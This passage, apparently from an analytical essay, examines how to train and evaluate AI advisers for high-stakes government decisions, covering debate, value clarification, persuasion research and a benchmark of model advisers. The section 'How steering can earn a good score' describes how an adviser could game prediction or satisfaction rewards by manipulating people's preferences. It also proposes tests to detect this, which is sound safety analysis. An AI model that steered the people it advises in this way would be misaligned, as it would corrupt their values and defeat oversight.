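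But a debater wins by persuading the judge, so this is still proxy feedback. Obfuscated arguments are so long or complicated that an honest opponent can't locate the flaw, even if it suspects there is one. Cooper and colleagues consider them at least as serious a problem in philosophy as elsewhere, and the clarity rating in LMCA is partly meant to counter them. Debate also doesn't reveal considerations that neither side thinks of, and two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same ones.

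### Small runs and the cap offer

The cabinet can work out when small runs would be a crucial consideration. Suppose a signed cap that developers can get around is worth −20, because the government has accepted inspections and slowed its own companies for nothing. Let *s* be the probability that small runs can replace large ones. With the original 30% chance of a signature, the offer is worth

0.3 × [100(1 − s) − 20s] − 0.7 × 10 = 23 − 36s

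The offer stops being worthwhile when *s* is above about 64%. At 50%, it is still worth 5, so the possibility of small runs doesn't reverse the choice by itself. A 20% chance that the rival would cheat undetected doesn't either, because on its own it leaves the offer worth 12.2. But if both apply, and undetected cheating means a loss of 80 whether or not small runs work, a signed cap is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 80 = 16. The offer is then worth 0.3 × 16 − 7 = −2.2, and the cabinet shouldn't make it.

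Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration component" for an idea that isn't crucial by itself but might become crucial when combined with others. Experts who rated these two objections separately could correctly call each one serious but not decisive, and an adviser trained on their ratings might report that the plan was still worth pursuing. A developer should therefore also train the adviser to combine its objections and recalculate. This step is easy to check once the adviser has stated the probabilities and payoffs.

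Once someone has raised the possibility of small runs, government scientists could also test it by training groups of small models and seeing whether together they match a large one. Leaving cheating aside again, suppose *s* is 50% and a reliable answer arrives before the cabinet has to decide. The cabinet would make the offer, worth 23, if small runs couldn't replace large ones, and do nothing if they could. Testing first would be worth 11.5 on average, 6.5 more than making the offer without testing.

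The result would also give the adviser's developer verifiable feedback on an objection that people could previously judge only by opinion. The developer could reward objections that survive testing and penalise those that fail, though the adviser might then concentrate on objections that are easy to test. This reward also would not correct an adviser that never mentioned small runs. To correct that omission, the developer would have to give several advisers the same plan and penalise each one for missing important objections that another found.

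## Clarifying values: what can be measured when there may be no fixed answer

An adviser can point out that small runs might defeat the cap, but only the ministers can say how much a failed cap would matter to them. So far the cabinet has valued a cap that the rival secretly breaks at −80, on a scale where doing nothing is worth 0 and a working cap is worth 100. Call the size of that loss *L*. With a 30% chance of a signature and a 40% chance that the rival would then cheat, the offer is worth

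0.3 × (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × L) − 0.7 × 10 = 11 − 0.12L

The offer is worth 1.4 if L is 80 and −1 if L is 100, so the cabinet should make it only in the first case.

If the ministers already have a settled view of L, an adviser can learn it by asking questions, and a developer can check this by testing how well the adviser predicts their later choices. But the ministers may never have had to weigh national advantage against the risk of an accident. In that case they would work out an answer during the questioning, and a different adviser might have led them to a different one.

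### Prices and choices that disagree

The classic evidence for the second view comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). In three experiments, they had 261 male undergraduates choose one bet from each of several pairs and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair had the better chance of winning and the other had the larger prize. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one.

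Lichtenstein and Slovic also published an interview with a student who did this consistently. He chose Bet B all three times they offered him this pair:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result | His three prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 | 1,600 points | 150 points | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36 | 400 points | 100 points | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

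He probably wasn't being careless, because he repeated the contradiction each time. If he had stood by all his answers, someone could have sold him Bet A for 550 points, let him swap it for Bet B, and bought that back for 400. He would have been 150 points poorer and had no bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards.

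In *The construction of preference* (1995), Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if equally valid ways of asking about them produce different rankings of the options. He argues that people often build a preference while answering, rather than just reporting one they already had.

Some preferences don't depend on how the question is asked. The ministers would prefer a working cap to a secretly broken one, for example. But their answers about trade-offs can change with the wording. A minister might choose a treaty that shortens the lead by six months and halves the risk of an accident over having no treaty. If asked how many months she would give up to halve the risk, she might say three, because the question draws her attention to the months.

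### Getting from slogans to numbers

The adviser can start from Keeney's distinction between means and fundamental objectives, asking why each stated aim matters until the minister says that something matters in itself. A minister who wants to keep the lead might say that it stops the rival from making threats, and that this matters because the country should be able to govern itself. The lead is then a means, and a treaty that protected the country in some other way could make up for losing part of the lead.

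The adviser still has to find out how much of one thing the minister would give up for another. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, list 13 kinds of method for doing this with patients. One is the standard gamble, in which a patient chooses between living in a certain state of health and taking a gamble between perfect health and death. In the cap example, a minister would choose between doing nothing and a signed cap that works with probability *p* and otherwise fails through secret cheating. If she finds the two equally good, then

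L = 100 × p / (1 − p)

An answer of 44% puts L at about 79, and an answer of 50% puts it at 100. Few people could feel confident about a difference of six percentage points, yet it is enough to reverse the recommendation.

In a discrete-choice experiment, the minister instead chooses repeatedly between packages that differ in, say, months of lead, accident risk and access for inspectors. Software then finds the weights that best explain her choices. *Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool* (2025) reviews such tools for patients. The designer usually has to list the relevant features in advance, and Witteman and colleagues warn that users may then be unable to add what the designer left out. That is a serious limitation if people facing important decisions list only about half of the values that matter to them, as in the research Keeney cites.

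A language model doesn't have this limitation, because it can ask about anything. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of finding out what a person wants, with 388 participants. In three of them, GPT-4 questioned the person for up to five minutes, using borderline cases, yes-or-no questions or open questions. The other three didn't use a language model to ask the questions. The topics were which articles a person would want to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The participants then judged new cases, and the model predicted their answers.

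In 6 of 10 settings, predictions improved more after the model asked people questions than after people wrote their own description of what they wanted. The differences on the moral question weren't statistically significant. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu", so people's first statements can fail to match their later judgments even on technical matters.

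Li and colleagues scored the model by the probability it gave to each person's actual answer. This is fine for comparing methods, but as a training reward it would teach a model to exaggerate its confidence, as would penalising the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. The Brier score avoids this problem.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to identify the values behind people's slogans. GPT-4 interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good thing the slogan protected, or what the person had paid attention to when making a similar choice. It then wrote a "values card" listing those things, which the person could edit. About 97% of participants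 arrived at a card, including some who began with "Abortion is murder".

To combine the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. A majority vote linked the two values, and these links formed a "moral graph". Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value hadn't ranked highest.

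However, the researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect good storytelling. A simple check would be to write an equally sympathetic story for the opposite change and see whether people reject it.

### When several people have to agree

Members of a cabinet may put very different values on a broken cap. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system for such disagreements called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write an opinion. One model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticise it, and the system repeats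 the process to produce a revised statement.

In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. According to the essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the simulated election contributed most to this success. The system at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but gave the minority too much weight after the round of criticism.

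Groups also ended up less divided, which didn't happen when people only shared their opinions with one another. Tessler and colleagues trained the model to maximise the group's approval of the statement. Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"* (2024) quotes Tessler telling reporters that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator", but approval can come from changing people's minds as well as from finding what they already share. It can also come from vague wording, since every minister might endorse a cap that "protects our security and reduces the risk of accidents" without the adviser learning what L is.

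The recommendation can also depend on the rule for combining ministers' views. Suppose three ministers put L at 60, 70 and 200. The first two would make the offer and would win a vote. The average is 110, which makes the offer worth −2.2, so an adviser using the average would recommend against it. Averaging treats one person's 200 as equal to another's, and it lets a minister gain influence by exaggerating. Voting avoids these problems but doesn't account for how much worse a broken cap might really be for the third minister. Better questioning can't settle which rule the cabinet should use.

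### Evidence from patients

Medicine has by far the most measured evidence on clarifying values. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, website or similar tool that explains treatment or testing options and helps people work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), the latest review of these tools by the research network Cochrane, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

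People with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely as those with usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). If 30% would make such a choice with usual care, about 53% would with an aid. This evidence is of moderate certainty and comes from only 21 of the trials. Decision aids also made people feel about 8 points surer of their values on a 100-point scale, but made no difference to how much they regretted the decision.

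Much of this benefit could come from better information. Witteman and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of clarifying values by pooling trials that compared explicit exercises with no exercise or with encouragement to think about what matters. The exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their values by 4 percentage points. Exercises that calculated which option best fitted the person's stated values did better than the others. The researchers note that this result may be partly circular, because such exercises show people which choice would count as a match.

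The result depends on how researchers score the match between a person's attitude and their choice. One common method, the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, combines eight questions about the facts, four ratings of the person's attitude, and a record of whether the person took the test. Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* that more than four correct answers count as good knowledge and an attitude score above 22 counts as positive. Two well-informed people who score 22 and 23 and both take the test therefore get opposite results, because only the second person's attitude counts as positive and so matches the choice.

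A more basic problem is that the measure compares an attitude with an action but doesn't account for where the attitude came from. A minister who likes the cap and votes for it would count as consistent even if he liked it only because a persuasive adviser had just praised it. Sprosen and colleagues examined 16 earlier reviews and found no consensus on how to measure informed choice. In two of those reviews, only 6% to 16% of studies reported any evidence that their measures were valid.

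The measures also give conflicting results. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, tested an exercise that adapts its questions to earlier answers. It improved the match between values and choices, but people didn't feel any clearer about their values or less torn about the decision. Sometimes there is little room for improvement. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* describes a prenatal screening trial in which 94.2% of people with a decision aid chose consistently, compared with 92.7% without one.

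A company could use more of this research than a cabinet could. Its managers decide every few months how much profit to give up for growth, so an adviser can predict some of those decisions and learn from its mistakes. Thousands of patients also face the same choice between two operations, so researchers can find out in advance which features matter. A cabinet faces its choice only once and is choosing for millions of people. Unlike a patient alone with a website, its members also have reasons to hide their views from one another.

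### How steering can earn a good score

A developer could train an adviser to clarify values by rewarding it for predicting a person's later choices, producing answers that stay the same over time, reaching conclusions the person endorses after reflection, or increasing the person's satisfaction. The adviser could do well on any of these measures by changing what the person wants.

The best evidence of how easily this could happen is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford with 6,923 participants. Conversations of about 14 minutes with an AI told to argue for a policy moved people's agreement by roughly 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite competitive debaters. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. A developer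 wouldn't tell a values adviser to persuade people, but could still train it to do so by rewarding the wrong thing.

An adviser scored on predicting someone's choices can improve its score by changing what that person chooses. Suppose a minister is torn and would favour safety over advantage in 60% of test cases. An adviser that knows this can expect a Brier score of 0.24 at best. If it talks her into a simple rule, so that she favours safety 95% of the time, it can expect about 0.05, although it has learned nothing about what she wanted before. Li and colleagues looked for this kind of shift and found none, but they compared groups' answers, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. They also hadn't trained GPT-4 on the prediction score.

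The developer could have people answer the test cases before they meet the adviser and keep those answers hidden from it. The adviser would then earn no reward for steering people, but it would also earn none for real clarification that led someone to correct a first answer she had never thought through.

Stability is a better safeguard. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Asking the ministers again after half a year would therefore reveal much of the effect of a single persuasive conversation. But the cabinet may have to decide sooner, and an adviser in daily use could keep renewing its influence. A stable answer can also be unsound, as with the student who priced Bet B at exactly 400 points three times and still contradicted himself.

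Endorsement and satisfaction are easier for an adviser to earn by steering people. In the persuasion study, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied (r = 0.05), and false claims made them feel they had learned a lot just as true ones did. In a further experiment, compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to the AI increased people's donations to charity by over three times as much as talking to a professional canvasser did. People also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. A minister could be misled by such an adviser and still, after reflection, endorse the conclusion and be pleased with the experience.

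Slowing the adviser down would help a little. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it was about as persuasive as the debaters, no longer better than them. Forbidding it to supply facts would go too far, because ministers can't weigh an accident sensibly without knowing what one might involve.

### Testing for the adviser's influence

A developer could test for steering by making two copies of an adviser and secretly instructing one to favour the cap and the other to oppose it. Each would help volunteers work out how bad a broken cap would be. If the volunteers' answers depend on which copy they get, the conversations are steering them. Suppose L averages 70 with the first copy and 110 with the second. The offer is then worth 2.6 with the first and −2.2 with the second, so the adviser's instructions determine whether the offer is worth accepting.

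A small study could measure this. If volunteers' values of L have a standard deviation of 40, about 250 people assigned to each copy would be enough to detect a difference of 10 between the two groups' averages, with the same error rates as in the earlier calculations. The developer could then train the adviser's questioning to reduce that difference.

An adviser could also make the difference disappear by having no effect, so the developer would need to reward it for resolving contradictions too. To measure this, the developer would ask for L in two ways, once through a gamble and once through choices between treaties, and check whether the answers are closer after the conversation than before. A program can compute both measures without anyone having to judge the advice. Neither would detect a bias that both copies shared, such as a habit of describing everything in terms of national security,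 and neither can show that the final answer was right. If people construct such preferences as they go, there may be no right answer, and a fair process may be the most a developer can ask for.

Predictions of what people will choose do fairly well on the five tests for verifiable feedback. Developers can observe the choices within minutes and recruit thousands of people. Credit is harder to assign in real decisions, because a minister who votes against the offer may care a lot about the lead or may just expect the rival to cheat. Hypothetical choices with stated probabilities remove that ambiguity. Witteman and colleagues found no sign that results differed between hypothetical and real decisions, though they wanted more evidence. A hundred answers from one minister all depend on the same few trade-offs, so they can't be counted as independent cases. The part most clearly fails the test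 of whether a high score requires the skill, because steering people's choices can also produce a high score.

For the cap, the adviser may not need a precise value of L. If the chance of cheating is 20%, the offer is worth 17 − 0.06L, which is positive until L reaches about 283. Ministers who put L at 60, 70 and 200 can all support the offer, and more questions would only give the adviser more chances to influence them. At a 40% chance of cheating, the offer stops being worthwhile when L is above about 92, so the ministers' disagreement matters. The adviser should then tell them the threshold, show each minister where their own answers conflict, and leave them to decide.

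## Whether strong parts can stand in for weak ones

An adviser might tell ministers how bad a broken cap would have to be before they should drop the offer, then leave the decision to them. It would be relying on people for the part of judgment it lacks. Sometimes another of the adviser's skills might make up for the missing part instead. If developers could count on that, they would not need to train every part well.

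### The case for the weakest link

Consultants who use the decision-quality checklist assume that strength in one requirement cannot make up for weakness in another. Strategic Decisions Group's *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016) compares the six requirements to links in a chain, which is no better than its weakest link. The consultancy's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) has decision-makers rate each requirement from 0 to 100%, and the lowest rating becomes the rating of the whole decision.

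On this scale, 100% means that further improvement isn't worth the effort, so even a rough forecast can score 100%. For the original offer, an estimate of "between 20% and 50%" needs no more work, because the whole range is above the threshold of about 9%. A low rating already means that the part could still harm this decision, which makes the rule easier to accept but less informative. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* applies the rule only to an element that is "seriously weak". Both organisations offer the rule as practical advice, without measurements.

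Kremer (1993) gave a related idea a mathematical form in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned in the cold. In his model, a worker's skill is the average share of a product's value that remains after that worker's task, and output is proportional to all the workers' skills multiplied together. If the parts of an adviser's judgment combined the same way, four parts at 0.9 and one at 0.3 would give a score of 0.9⁴ × 0.3, or about 0.20.

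The model also implies that improving a weak part raises the score more when the other parts are strong. Raising the weak part from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.066 to this adviser's score, but would add only 0.006 if the other four were at 0.5.

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026), which estimates how far AI can take over jobs, cites Kremer but uses a stricter rule. It scores a task by its weakest step, so if AI can fully do four steps and can't do the fifth at all, the task scores 0, even though the average is 0.8. Under Kremer's rule, strong parts still count, so perfecting the adviser's four strong parts would raise its score from 0.20 to 0.30. Kremer does rule out replacing quality with quantity, such as one good chef with two mediocre ones.

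*Bounded by Risk* scores a whole occupation by adding up its task scores, weighted by importance. It makes sense to judge an adviser's tasks separately in a similar way, because an adviser that reads foreign leaders badly might spoil the cabinet's treaty but still give good advice on domestic safety rules.

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai expects that even AIs that want to guide people through the transition to more capable AI will, by default, reason too poorly about philosophy to do it well. He proposes that strategically competent AIs help people arrange a pause. Their strategic skill would then stand in for philosophical skill, because a pause would gain time without requiring them to answer the philosophical questions. They would still have to notice their own weakness, though, and an AI that reasons badly about philosophy may also misjudge how badly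 it does so.

An adviser's weakest part matters more when a rival can look for it and exploit it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that damaging a single link in a chain can do great harm. A rival that knew the cabinet's adviser was bad at reading intentions could stage gestures of goodwill, and the adviser's excellent forecasts of chip production would not help the cabinet see through them. Floods don't adapt to an adviser's weaknesses, so the weakest part should matter less in planning flood defences than in negotiating treaties.

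### The case for compensation

Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research think an AI that manages AI risk could compensate for some weaknesses with its strengths. For example, they tentatively think it could do without top human experts' ability to learn a new field from relatively few examples, because it can learn from more data and has other advantages. If no single AI checks work reliably enough, several could check it, though this would take more time.

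A weakness might also be temporary. Greenblatt and Stastny hope for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AIs that people defer to are wise and well-intentioned enough to make their successors wiser and better-intentioned. They are fairly confident that something like this exists, but less sure how hard it would be to reach.

They also hold that strengths cannot make up for every weakness. An AI could improve some of its specialised skills after taking over the work, but it would need wisdom, conceptual ability and large-scale strategic ability from the start. Deciding how to improve an AI safely requires those same abilities, so people should make such decisions until AIs can make them better than people can. Both views therefore treat some weaknesses as disqualifying, but they disagree about how far an adviser's strengths can make up for its other weaknesses once it has passed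 the minimum.

### What different rules imply

Economists can express this whole range of views with one formula, a constant-elasticity average:

Q = (Σ wᵢ × xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), summed over the parts *i*, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Q is the overall quality of the advice, and xᵢ is the quality of part *i*, from 0 to 1. wᵢ is that part's weight, and the weights sum to 1. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one part can replace another, and ρ is an exponent determined by σ. When σ is infinite, the formula gives the ordinary average. As σ approaches 1, it approaches the geometric mean, and as σ approaches 0, it approaches the minimum.

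The table shows the results for an adviser with four parts at 0.9 and one at 0.3, all equally weighted.

| How the parts combine | σ | Quality now | If the weak part rises to 0.4 | If the four strong parts rise to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths add | Infinite | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Little substitution | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| The minimum rules | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

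If strengths add, a developer could reasonably keep improving forecasting and ignore the weak part. At σ = 0.2, perfecting all four strong parts adds about 0.002, while a modest improvement in the weak one adds 0.13. The geometric mean is the fifth root of Kremer's product, so both rank advisers in the same order, and his model corresponds to σ = 1.

Nobody has measured σ for strategic judgment. The 0.2 is the elasticity in a model of economic growth by Charles Jones. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports the figure. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below 1 among tasks and project that accelerating automation would raise output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060, because tasks that still need people would limit growth. Bayesian Investor expects much faster growth, partly because of a different view of how general-purpose AI will be. These growth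 estimates don't show how forecasting and clarifying values combine in one adviser. Researchers also have no common scale for comparing 0.9 at forecasting with 0.3 at clarifying values.

Even a measured σ would be an average over very different decisions. A weak part does damage when its errors are large enough to change what the cabinet does. An adviser that was bad at clarifying values would do little harm to the cap decision if the chance of cheating were 20%, but could reverse the decision if the chance were 40%.

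### Four advisers in one game

*CivWorldBench*, from October 2026, is the closest thing to a direct test. Its researchers ran 475 worlds of the strategy game Freeciv, each with 3 to 10 computer-controlled civilizations, and paused them at 1,900 points to ask language models three levels of questions. In association forecasting, models had to predict quantities, such as treasuries and armies, and events, such as the capture of a city. In belief inference, they had to rank civilizations on hidden traits, such as aggression, and infer hidden rules, such as how often disasters strike. In intervention prediction, they had to predict what would happen if the researchers edited the game, for example by destroying cities.

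The main panel had eleven models, ranging from gpt-oss-120b to Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities, scoring 0.37 on a scale where extrapolating the recent trend scores 0 and the game's randomness limits scores to about 0.68. But on traits it scored −0.01, almost exactly chance, which is 0. The traits task is hard for everyone. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best on the panel, ordered 56% of pairs correctly, and a statistical model with privileged data on the civilizations' behaviour managed only 59%.

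Most models predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance but misjudged its size so badly that predicting no effect would have been more accurate. Many changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo edit, which had little or no relevant effect, as after a real one.

More capable models were better at forecasting, but not clearly better at inferring traits or rules. Across the panel of eleven models, rank on an index of general capability had a correlation of 0.84 with performance at forecasting quantities and 0.75 at forecasting events, but only 0.07 at inferring traits and 0.15 at inferring rules. For interventions, the correlation was 0.76 for the size of effects and 0.34 for their direction. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.6 is hard to distinguish from zero, so general capability might still help with inferring traits. But developers can't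 assume that a better general model will be much better at inferring opponents' traits.

The researchers then tested four models as advisers. The player, always Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, wrote a plan at one point in each of 36 worlds and revised it after either reviewing it alone or consulting an adviser. The researchers ran each version four times for 20 turns. The skill scores in the table measure how far each adviser got from a simple baseline towards the estimated best possible result. The change in game score is relative to the player's score after reviewing the plan alone.

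| Adviser | Forecasting | Beliefs | Interventions | Average skill | Change in game score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 22.0% | −0.66 | −2.70 to 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | 30.3% | +1.28 | −0.47 to 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | 24.9% | +1.40 | −0.26 to 3.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | 18.7% | +0.19 | −1.38 to 1.69 |

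Kimi had the worst result even though its forecasts were the best. The interval for every adviser's effect relative to the player's own review includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show that any single adviser improved on that review. Opus was ahead of Kimi by 1.94 points, with an interval that excludes zero (0.55 to 3.54), though the researchers didn't adjust for multiple comparisons. Sol led Kimi by 2.06 points, but that interval just includes zero.

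Ranking the advisers by their lowest skill score puts Opus and Sol almost level at the top, followed by Flash-Next and then Kimi. This nearly matches the ranking by results, whereas ranking by average skill puts Kimi above Flash-Next. The pattern slightly favours the weakest-link view, but it would also appear if reading beliefs were the most useful skill in this game. Sol also got the best result despite scoring lowest on interventions. Four advisers to one player in one game are too few to settle the question. Newer models may also have different skill profiles. GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't one of the advisers, scored 36.6 on the benchmark's overall index, compared with 29.5 for Opus.

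A longer experiment was no more decisive. Over 150 turns in each of 76 worlds, the player averaged 6.5 points more with advice from a second copy of Flash-Next, and 3.3 more with advice from Kimi, than it did without either adviser, but the intervals for both differences include zero.

The evidence was stronger that the advisers helped by adding options. The researchers picked whichever plan did best in two trial runs, then scored it on two other runs. Adding the four advised plans to the player's original and self-reviewed ones raised the score by 2.36 points (0.80 to 4.19). When the researchers instead picked plans using the advisers' forecasts, none of the four sets of forecasts produced a clear gain. Trial runs had made up for weak forecasts, but a cabinet choosing a treaty can't run such trials first.

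Useful advice can also come with a bad forecast. In the game where Opus's advice saved two cities, Opus had expected the player's original plan to score about 155 points. That plan scored between 83 and 111, while the plan based on Opus's advice scored 22 points more on average. The researchers chose this example because the advice had worked, so it doesn't show how often useful advice comes with a bad forecast.

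### Behaviour in place of motives

An adviser that can't tell what the rival's leaders want may still be able to forecast what they will do. A forecast is enough if the cabinet only needs to know whether the rival will admit inspectors next month. This approach fails when leaders with different aims behave alike until the decision the cabinet needs to predict.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the rival plans to cheat by complying for 23 months and breaking the cap in the 24th. A forecaster that predicts compliance every month would be right 98.3% of the time on average. If the chance of cheating were 50%, it would be right 97.9% of the time. With the earlier payoffs, the offer is worth 1.4 in the first case and −4 in the second. The cabinet should therefore make the offer only in the first case, even though the forecaster's expected accuracy is almost the same in both.

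*CivWorldBench* found a similar problem by checking models' predictions for the turns between the question and the final outcome. In 4.7% to 9.5% of cases, depending on the model, the final answer beat a simple trend but the intermediate predictions did not, so the model had reached a good answer without predicting well how the game would get there.

Predictions can still help people explain behaviour better. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) warn in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* that better predictions of behaviour don't always bring better understanding. They used machine learning to improve a simple model of how people judge moral dilemmas, step by step, until it was accurate but still easy to interpret. The method relied on a very large set of human decisions, and no cabinet has comparable data on a handful of foreign leaders.

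### Cautious plans in place of good forecasts

If an adviser can't forecast well, it can look for a plan that depends less on the forecast. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions that make it fail, and revise it to reduce those failures. They want a plan that does acceptably well across those futures, even if it isn't the best for the most likely one. Planners have used the method for water supplies, where forecasts of rainfall and demand decades ahead are unreliable.

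One way to compare plans without probabilities is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done. The table uses made-up values for a one-year cap that lapses unless both sides renew it.

| Plan | Honest rival signs | Cheating rival signs | Rival refuses | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cap | 100 | −80 | −10 | 80 |
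| One-year cap | 40 | −15 | −5 | 60 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The one-year cap has the smallest maximum regret, and the cabinet can work this out without knowing how likely the rival is to cheat. But with a 30% chance of a signature and a 20% chance of cheating after that, the one-year cap has an expected value of only 5.2, compared with 12.2 for the permanent cap. The one-year cap has the highest expected value of the three options only if the chance of cheating is between about 39% and 52%, so an adviser that could reliably tell when the chance is outside that range would still be useful.

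Sol's failed precaution in *CivWorldBench* did the same kind of harm. Sol estimated only a 7% chance of losing any city, and the player adopted a plan even more cautious than Sol advised. That plan scored 8 points lower than the player's original plan, which had kept all eight cities anyway.

Robust decision making also needs other parts of judgment to be strong. If nobody has thought of small training runs, the analysts won't include a future in which such runs make the cap ineffective. Someone also has to decide which results are acceptable, and that decision depends on the ministers' values.

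A reversible plan is only useful if the cabinet finds out in time that the plan should be reversed. If the rival cheats undetected during the first year, the ministers will probably renew the cap and face most of the loss they hoped to avoid. Some decisions have no reversible version. For example, once inspectors have seen inside a data centre, the cabinet can't take that knowledge back from the rival.

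### Many objections in place of insight

An adviser that rarely has a penetrating idea could produce many ordinary objections and hope that one is important. If each has an independent 2% chance of being important, 200 objections have a 98% chance of including at least one that is. Kremer's rule that quantity can't replace quality doesn't apply if someone can recognise the important objections and discard the rest.

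The result then depends on the judge, as in the best-of-*n* calculation. About 4 of the 200 objections would be important. A judge that accepted all 4 and 29% of the rest would forward about 61 objections. One that accepted all 4 but only 5% of the rest would forward about 14, few enough for a panel of experts to discuss properly.

Writing more objections won't make up for a model's blind spot. If there is a 30% chance that the model would never produce the crucial consideration, the chance of finding it can't exceed 70%, however many objections the model writes. Using several models would help only if they had different blind spots.

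### Predicting a considered judgment

Questions about values may have no outcome to check, but people might answer them differently after thinking for a long time. An adviser weak at such questions could instead forecast what a minister or a panel of experts would conclude after a month of study. If this worked, skill at forecasting could substitute for skill at clarifying values, and perhaps for skill at finding crucial considerations.

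*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), from a joint project between Ought and the University of Oxford, was an early attempt to predict careful judgments mostly from quick ones. Careful judgments take longer to collect. Evans's slides on the project, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe an agent that takes whichever action would win the most approval after slow judgment.

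More than 800 people gave about 25,000 probability judgments across two tasks. In the first, they decided which of two quantities was larger, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a first answer within 15 seconds and could revise it over the next four minutes. In the second, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, with up to eight minutes in total and access to a search engine. The researchers then tried to predict the final answers.

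For the quantities, the best method had a mean squared error of 0.098, compared with 0.138 for predicting 50% every time. When most of the slow judgments were removed from the training data, the best error was 0.112, still better than predicting 50%, so the quick judgments helped. The gains on political statements were smaller. But the researchers concluded that the dataset had serious limitations, because quick and slow answers were too similar and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. One of the two best methods ignored both the wording of the question and who was answering.

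The study also considered a hypothetical predictor that knew the true answer and assumed everyone would reach it with full confidence. Its error for the quantities was 0.216, worse than predicting 50% every time, because people were often unsure or wrong even after thinking. Similarly, an adviser trained to predict a panel's conclusions would learn to reproduce the panel's mistakes.

Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects the project to a more ambitious plan in which people would use AI tools to reach better judgments than they could alone. Developers would train a fast system to predict those judgments, and that system could then help people reach still better ones. Ought (2019) described experiments with human participants on delegating open-ended questions, such as whether to have a medical procedure.

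Language models have since removed one obstacle, because they can understand the questions. Park and colleagues' simulations predicted individuals' survey answers fairly well, and the conceptual reasoning judge learned to match expert ratings more closely. But answering a survey or rating a short argument takes minutes, far less than a cabinet's month of deliberation.

To test somewhat longer reflection, a developer could ask volunteers how bad a broken cap would be, once after ten minutes and again after a week, without letting them talk to the adviser in between. The second answers would give verifiable feedback on the adviser's predictions of what people conclude after a week. The adviser would still have to extrapolate to longer periods, and a few extra days might not reveal what would change someone's mind after a year.

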